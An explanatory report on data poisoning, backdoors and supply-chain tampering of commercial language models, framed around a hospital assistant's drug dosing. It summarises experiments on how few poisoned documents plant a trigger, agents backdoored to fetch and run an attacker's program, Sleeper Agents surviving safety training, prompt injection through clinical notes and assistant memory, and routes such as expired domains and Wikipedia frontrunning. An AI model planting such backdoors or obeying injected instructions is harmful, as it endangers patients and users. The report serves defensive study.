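# Data Poisoning, Supply-Chain Compromise and Unchecked Answers in Commercial Language Models Used for High-Stakes Decisions

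## What is a commercial language model made from, and who can tamper with it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on enormous quantities of writing. A few companies train the most capable models and sell access to them, and other organisations build those models into products for physicians, lawyers, bank staff and civil servants. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can also tamper with the model's files, the software around it, or the documents it consults when answering a question.

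Some of the best recent figures on how far professionals rely on these products come from medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% said they used it to summarise research and standards of care. Usage logs, which don't depend on self-reports, exist for OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a *JAMA* study described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 33.1% of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, compared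 with 13.9% for diagnosis, and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. Treatment queries included adjusting drug doses, according to Arab 48's Arabic news report *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026).

### How a dose gets onto the screen

A physician might ask a hospital's AI assistant how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with failing kidneys and receive a suggested dose within seconds.

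Commercial language models are trained on other people's writing. In its public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI names one text collection, Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. It describes its other public datasets in general terms, such as "broad, multi-domain text and image datasets". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code, data and models. The same form has a heading for datasets that a company licenses from rightsholders. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 also lists private datasets and synthetic data, which is text that a machine generated for training.

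Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer runs this text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. The pretrained model continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here examples of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new ones. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model's answers score higher.

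The finished weights are files. The provider (the company that builds or sells the model) may keep them on its own servers and charge for access, or publish them for anyone to download. Sometimes a third company hosts the model. For example, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* lists Amazon's cloud service as a second way to access that model. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. It can license a ready-made cloud model, fine-tune an open one on its own machines, or buy a commercial service for one task (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*). Privacy rules often push hospitals towards models they can run locally (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*).

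When the physician's question arrives, the hospital's software adds standing instructions and fetches passages that seem relevant, perhaps a dosing guideline and the patient's latest kidney results. This step is called retrieval. OpenEvidence (2026), for example, advertises answers grounded in material from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the Cochrane Library and other partners. The model then writes its answer using both its weights and the fetched text. A model that can also act through tools, such as by changing the patient's medication list, is called an agent. The physician reads the answer and signs an order, and a nurse gives the drug.

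### Who could interfere along the way

A model's AI supply chain includes everyone and everything that contributes to the deployed model, from the web page to the dose calculator. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control some of the training data, the model itself, the outside material it reads while in use, or only the questions put to it. The table applies that scheme to the blood thinner example. Its last column is an inference from who handles what, and nobody has measured it.

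| Step | Who could alter it | Access needed | Who could see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone whose pages a crawler collects | The ability to publish or edit a web page | The provider, by searching its training text; the hospital and the physician could not |
| Licensed or private data | The supplier's staff, or an intruder there | Write access before delivery | The provider, if it can compare copies; the hospital and the physician could not |
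| Post-training data | People who write or rate example answers; insiders | A place in the data work, or in the training system | Whoever runs that training, whether provider or product vendor; the physician could not |
| Weights | Insiders; for open models, anyone who uploads an altered copy | Write access to the files, or a victim who downloads the wrong ones | The provider on its own servers; a hospital with local files, if it has a trusted original for comparison; the physician could not |
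| Hosting and software | Cloud or vendor staff, authors of third-party code, intruders | Write access to a server or a code package | Whoever runs that part; hospital IT only for what it runs itself |
| Retrieved guidelines and records | Publishers, hospital staff, the author of an imported letter | The right to edit or submit one document | The hospital, from its logs; the physician, on opening the source; the provider rarely |
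| Tools, such as a dose calculator | The tool's maker, hospital IT, intruders | Control of the tool or of its data | The hospital; the physician, if the screen shows the inputs |
| Answer and order | Anyone who controls the display or a staff account | A login, or control of the hospital's software | The physician, pharmacist or nurse; the patient hardly ever |

The first row differs from the rest because the attacker needs no relationship with anybody in the chain. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that an outsider can reach pretraining by putting content on the web, while attacks on later stages assume access that an ordinary web user lacks. The outsider has little control, though, because a crawler may never collect the page and the developer may discard it. OpenAI's summary for the earlier GPT-5.5 mentions quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering.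 An attack can succeed if a small number of documents get through. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports an experiment in which 250 were enough.

Post-training involves fewer people, but outsiders can still influence it. Developers may deliberately gather example answers and ratings from many people, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and any participant could submit bad ones. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads examples and gets back a customised model without seeing the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists that interface among the ways an attacker can weaken a model's safety training. This matters to a hospital mainly when it buys from a vendor that has customised another developer's model, because the hospital then depends on the conduct of both.

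A provider can also miss changes to training text that it holds, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large collection may be very difficult. Tampering with a finished model can be hard to notice too, because Goh and colleagues say that a tampered model can keep its normal scores on standard tests.

### What a poisoner may be after

The crudest aim is to degrade the model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which one attack was meant to impair the model's overall functioning, a form of denial of service. In the hospital, the assistant would return nonsense to everyone. This would waste money and time, but the staff would quickly notice and stop using it.

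The second aim in that experiment was to plant a false belief. A model with this fault might give anyone who asks the fluent but false answer that kidney failure requires no change in the dose of the blood thinner, while everything else about it could look normal. A pharmacist who tests that particular fact will catch the error, so the attack relies on nobody testing it.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular word, string or situation, called the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor could give the correct dose in every test the hospital runs, then a dangerous one when the trigger appears in a patient's notes. Attackers have a reason to choose a rare trigger because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain in their glossary, one that is common in normal use would worsen the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

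In practice the last two aims overlap. If a model gives false advice about only one drug, an investigator could call the drug's name a trigger or the advice a planted belief. The share of ordinary questions that the fault affects matters more to the hospital than the label, because it determines whether routine testing has any chance of finding the fault.

### Four explanations for one wrong dose

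Suppose the assistant suggests ten times the right amount. One explanation is that somebody poisoned the model by planting bad training data, which changed its weights. Every customer using that model is then exposed to the same fault, and taking down the web pages that contained the bad data will not fix it, because the model has already been trained on them.

A prompt injection could produce the same number even if the model's weights are sound. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while in use, so that it follows them instead of the user's. This works because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Goh and colleagues suggest that imported clinical notes could carry such instructions. The fault disappears once the hospital removes the note and anything the assistant stored from it.

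The third possibility is a compromised component. An intruder may have swapped the weights file, changed the dose calculator or edited a figure in the guideline database. The guideline case is often confused with other attacks. An edited figure is not a prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. It is also not data poisoning in the sense used here, because the model never trained on it, although some researchers do speak of poisoning a retrieval database. The fix is to restore the correct document.

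Language models also make mistakes without an attacker, so Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks. Artsi and colleagues recount a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established drug-interaction databases flagged 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. In another study, only 33 of 100 emergency-department discharge summaries written by GPT-4 were free of errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a far newer consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Because models make mistakes this often without tampering, one wrong dose is weak evidence of sabotage, and real sabotage is easier to hide.

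Even the trade press confuses these causes. ITPro's article on data poisoning includes a practice that Microsoft's researchers named "AI recommendation poisoning". In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offer an AI summary. The prompts contain instructions for the reader's assistant to remember a brand as a trusted source. These are prompt injections aimed at the assistant's memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next, and not at its training data. A user can remove the effect by clearing that memory. Goh and colleagues warn that hospital staff may make the opposite mistake, taking a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system and so looking for it in the wrong place.

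### Why the dose is high-stakes, and what the hospital can inspect

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would do severe harm, would be hard to undo, and must be caught quickly if it is to be caught before anyone acts. The blood thinner decision meets all three criteria. Too much can cause a fatal bleed and too little a stroke, a nurse cannot take back an injection, and the physician may have only a minute to check the dose. A bank's refusal of a loan can also hurt someone badly, but the bank can reverse it a week later if someone reviews it. The time needed to check an answer also depends on expertise, because an unfamiliar answer takes longer to verify. In the OpenEvidence data that Arab 48 reports, the share of queries outside the doctor's own field ranged from 35% for cancer and blood specialists to 88% for emergency physicians.

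Deployers can change some of this through system design. Goh and colleagues suggest that a discharge assistant might prepare medication changes but need a clinician's approval before it updates the list. This leaves a little more time to reverse a mistake, provided the clinician reads the proposed changes and does not fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

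Inspecting the model itself is harder. A company that trains a model can search the training text, look at earlier versions of the weights, and train again without a suspect source. A hospital that downloads open weights can freeze one version and test it as long as it likes, but it seldom has the training data. A customer who reaches the model over the internet sees only the questions and answers, plus whatever the provider chooses or is obliged to publish. AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* records that, for one major model of late 2025, even the basic summary was missing when independent evaluators looked for it.

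The product may also change after the hospital has tested it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that found only 11 studies, notes that continuous updates limit what any one evaluation can establish. The review reports that the service avoided invented citations but made errors in interpreting accurately cited sources. A link to a real guideline therefore lets the physician check the source but doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for Swiss physicians, most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis and examination questions, so the tools' reliability on treatment and dosing remains largely unknown.

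## How much poisoned text does it take, and does the effect survive later training?

The hospital cannot tell how much poisoned text its provider's model was trained on, or whether later training removed the effect. Researchers study both questions by deliberately poisoning data, training their own models on it and testing the finished models. Training a large model is expensive, so nearly all the models in these experiments are far smaller than those that hospitals and banks buy.

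### From a share of the text to a number of documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested a rate of 0.1%. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. To turn the models into chatbots, the researchers fine-tuned them on example answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which shifts a model towards the better of two answers.

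The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions it had received, or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and planted a false fact or a preference for one product over another. All except the harmful-requests attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest. With the trigger present, some models produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts, and without it they looked the same as clean models. This attack still had an effect when the researchers cut the share of poisoned text to 0.001%. However, they counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as survival, which is a lenient standard.

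Zhang and colleagues note that a rate of 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the training data. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and attackers would have to supply more too. The experiment could not show whether they do, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given rate always meant the same number of poisoned documents.

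### 72 models and 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of poisoned documents independently of the amount of training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, making eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random places and repeated the training three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

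The attack was the gibberish backdoor from the 2024 experiment. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The researchers chose this attack because they could measure its effect in a model that had only been pretrained, whereas many other planted behaviours appear only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to measure whether the attack worked. A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the perplexity of the text is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the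 trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the experiment show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest.

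A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The poisoning rate is 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% for the smallest, which trained on 12 billion. The smallest model was not much easier to poison than the others, although it should have been if the rate were what mattered, because its rate was more than 20 times that of the largest.

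Of the three numbers of poisoned documents the researchers tried, 250 was the smallest that worked, and the true minimum may be lower. Anthropic's charts show the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The result also concerns raw text predictors that print nonsense, which are very different from an assistant that gives a physician a plausible but wrong dose.

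### Where the number matters and where the rate does

To test whether the result was specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues resumed training from a published intermediate version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The training data included documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the models had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

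The number varies between set-ups, however. In another test, the researchers inserted poison at one of three points in Pythia's training: about a quarter of the way through, halfway through or near the end. All three versions learned the German backdoor after four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each, or roughly 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, and each batch provides only one, however much poison it contains. "Near-constant" therefore means only that adding clean data hardly changes the number required, and 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor or every model.

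The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model now several generations old. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Increasing the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

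An experiment from another group allows a rough check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one of two competing brands, such as one car maker over another. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They reported their results by poisoning rate, but the rates are easy to convert into tokens:

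| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Shift towards the planted brand after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | about 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | about 284,000 | 11.1 points |

The last two rows have nearly the same number of poisoned tokens and similar effects, despite a tenfold difference in rate. The first and last rows have the same rate but very different effects. The models also differ in size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of number or rate, but they are consistent with the number of poisoned tokens mattering more than their rate.

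The poisoning rate matters when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than a matching clean model does. They found that Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity. Doubling the rate therefore multiplies that increase by about 2ᵃ. Both C and a varied with model size and training length.

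A fully trained model is near a minimum of its error, where a small change barely raises the error. The paper proves that, under smooth conditions, the damage should therefore grow with the square of the poisoning rate, so that a = 2. Surprisingly, the measured exponents were not whole numbers. The paper argues that this can happen when much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples, because a model that learns from those examples also learns more from the poisoned text. The argument is exact for a simplified mathematical model but is only a hypothesis for real language models.

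The two kinds of harm plausibly differ because clean text counteracts one much more than the other, although none of these experiments tests this directly. Random bad text affects the same ordinary predictions as good text, so more good text dilutes it. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean text hardly ever contains, so clean text does little to correct it. This favours the more dangerous attacker, because planting a hidden fault may need only a fixed number of documents, while ruining a model for everybody needs a noticeable share of its data.

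### What later training removes

Providers modify a pretrained model before selling it, so a backdoor also has to survive those changes. Further training on clean text weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the German backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. When all the poison came at the start of Llama 3.1's fine-tuning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

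They also imitated safety training on a small scale by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But these examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a provider that doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot write matching corrections. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and did not demonstrate a complete attack from poisoned web text to finished assistant.

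The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have hidden behaviours, including inserting vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, particularly in smaller models.

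Zhang and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. An outsider who can only publish web pages has no such access. When Zhang and colleagues planted a comparable safety-breaking backdoor during pretraining, it did not survive later training. In the example they print from their 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger still disrupted the answer, but it produced incoherent text instead of the harmful help the attacker wanted.

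By the end of 2025, researchers had shown that poisoned pretraining data could make small chatbots produce gibberish, leak their instructions and make biased comparisons, and that these effects could last. They had also shown that someone with access to fine-tuning could plant more harmful behaviour that lasted. Nobody had shown that poisoned pretraining data alone could make a model take a harmful action after a full course of clean post-training.

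### A harmful action that survived

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, reports that result. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and put poison only in this pretraining data. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. This fairly thorough post-training consisted of fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 example answers, about 15,000 of them for safety, then preference training on safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

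The planted action was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time after the model's release, so a single backdoor would allow many kinds of harm.

The researchers tried two types of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company might type such a path in an innocent request, triggering the attack without further action by the attacker.

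Each agent attempted about 1,000 test prompts, 32 times each. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command | Share of single attempts that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
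| Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The researchers prefer the any-of-32 figure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a person making one request.

Comparing the two columns also shows that, in one of the three rare-string runs, the backdoor was concentrated in a minority of prompts. In that run, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 73% of them (1 − 0.9604³²), but they did so on only 20%. The backdoor worked about one time in five on those prompts and never appeared on the others. An investigator who tried the right trigger on one of the other prompts could easily conclude that the agent had no backdoor.

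Post-training did not weaken the ordinary-path backdoor. The any-of-32 figure was 30.2% straight after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers explain that the first figure was low because the raw model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so in this case the provider's own clean training helped the backdoor take effect.

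The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. When the poisoned documents were imitation chats in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, the ordinary-path figure for the 4-billion agent was 3.2%. When they were ordinary prose that stated the connection as a fact, like technical documentation, it was 92.7%. The researchers suggest that imitation chats teach a habit of response, which later training on real chats can overwrite, while a stated fact becomes part of what the model has learned about the world, which post-training on tool use does not contradict. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats, so if this explanation is right, some of the earlier failures may be due more to the style of the poison than to the strength of post-training.

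Capability tests showed no meaningful difference between poisoned and clean models. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After all the post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right opening command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent, and matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean agents never produced it. A buyer who compared only test scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned model.

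### Why "250 documents" does not carry over

The two results together do not support the conclusion that 250 web pages can make a commercial agent run an attacker's program.

The agent researchers equate a rate of 0.01% with 50,000 documents, so their main rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000, or 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Their documents were shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so it is fairer to compare the volume of text. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, which is still about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. Document counts are also an awkward measure because, as Anthropic observes, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

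*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also reports runs with much less poison. In one run with 2,500 poisoned documents, a rate of 0.0005%, the rare string made the 4-billion-parameter agent produce the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The single-attempt rate was 0.07%. A run with 50,000 poisoned documents gave a lower result, 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance. None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents showed an effect, including one that used the ordinary file path in a 4-billion-parameter model.

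The 2,500-document run contained about 500,000 tokens of poisoned text, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Every model trained in the gibberish experiment produced nonsense when given the trigger, but the 2,500-document run produced the planted command for about 14 prompts in 1,000, after 32 attempts at each.

Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between the two behaviours. A gibberish attack succeeds if the model produces any nonsense, and the model does not have to understand the request. The agent had to write one particular working command, in a conversation format that none of the poisoned documents had used. It had also been through three rounds of clean post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models straight after pretraining. The poison and the measures of success also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors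 one at a time. Anthropic had already warned in 2025 that the gibberish result might not hold for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

Half a million documents is not necessarily the minimum. For the ordinary file path, by far the more effective trigger, the researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but with nothing in between, so the number needed could be anywhere in that range. Getting text into a training set is also difficult. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a web page would succeed.

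### Do larger models hold on to poison?

Commercial models are much larger than any of these, so it matters whether size makes the problem better or worse. The experiments disagree.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the effect grew with model size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ordinary file path triggered the planted command on 13.1% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion agent and 92.7% in the 4-billion agent, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The rare string triggered it on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts. The researchers suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

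Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after clean fine-tuning. Before and after fine-tuning, they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the two brand names swapped. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model shifted 18.6 points towards the planted brand and kept 7.4 points of that shift (about 40%) after fine-tuning. The 709-million-parameter model shifted 20.7 points and kept 0.9 (about 4%), and the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted 19.0 points and kept 2.6 (about 14%).

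| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Model sizes | When and how the researchers measured it | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | After pretraining, by the increase in perplexity | Little, for a fixed number of documents |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | A harmful command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | After full post-training, by success in any of 32 attempts | Larger models showed it more often |
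| Graf and colleagues | A brand preference, with no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Before and after fine-tuning, by which answer was more probable | Larger models kept less of it |

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two sets of models overlap in size only between about 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and both provide little evidence around that range. The 0.6-billion agents ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% between training runs and the 1.7-billion agents from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a smaller agent could score higher than a larger one. In the brand experiment, the 1.3-billion model kept slightly more than the 709-million model did.

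Post-training also has more opportunity to correct some of these behaviours than others. A preference with no trigger can affect ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly. An action tied to a trigger does not appear during fine-tuning, because clean training examples do not contain the trigger. If this explanation is right, a false belief about drug doses in kidney failure would be more likely to fade than a backdoor. However, Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs persisted after both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used a different fine-tuning dataset and a wider range of planted claims, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

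The studies also allotted training data differently. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. In their main runs, the agent researchers trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. In a few additional runs, they scaled the clean text with the model and kept the poison at 50,000 documents with the rare string. The planted command then appeared on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results come from single runs and are probably noisy, but they show neither steady growth with size nor the constant effect one might expect if only the number of poisoned documents mattered.

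The agent experiment's researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter model, but say that confirming this would take a larger pretraining budget than theirs. They are extrapolating from a trend across three model sizes to models orders of magnitude larger. Many developers now also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. The experiment had no such stage, and the researchers say nobody knows how it would affect the poisoning.

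## Can outsiders get text into training data, and have they?

The experiments on poisoned models started with the poison already in the training data. An outsider has to get it there first, and researchers have estimated the odds of succeeding by a few routes. Propagandists and protesters have also been trying to influence commercial chatbots. The results are easy to see but hard to trace to training data.

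### Addresses that change hands

Some training datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents from the original sites, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever controls a site by then can serve different content, and calls this split-view poisoning. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, by buying a domain name that its owner has let lapse.

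The researchers studied ten such datasets, most of them images with captions. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Controlling 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, would have cost at most $60 in 2023. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a newer dataset. It was vulnerable on the day it came out because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it, and some domains had already lapsed.

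To check that people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, all from sites an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained an image model on the altered copy. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

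Buying domains to plant training data mainly threatens models that learn from images as well as text. Most training text comes from archives such as Common Crawl, which keeps its own copy of each page. Someone who buys a domain cannot change copies already in the archive, but can change what the next crawl collects.

### Edits that last just long enough

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism that was on a page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied, a method they call frontrunning.

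They tested the idea without editing anything. They estimated from past snapshots that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, and from 18 months of editing records that about 32% of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour. They then calculated article by article and estimated that a snapshot could have captured malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but they expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure. The estimates for Wikipedias in other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because the copying finishes sooner and its timing varies less.

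Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the collection. That is still many articles, and a backdoor seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A developer can discard any download whose code doesn't match. This blocks the attack but also discards a lot of good data, because a site changes an image's hash just by resizing it. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

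The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit would enter the snapshot only about 10% of the time (2.5 ÷ 24). Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used expired domains in this way. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

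### Comments under other people's articles

Graf and colleagues, who ran the brand-preference experiment, looked for a route that reaches the ordinary web and costs almost nothing. They chose public comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

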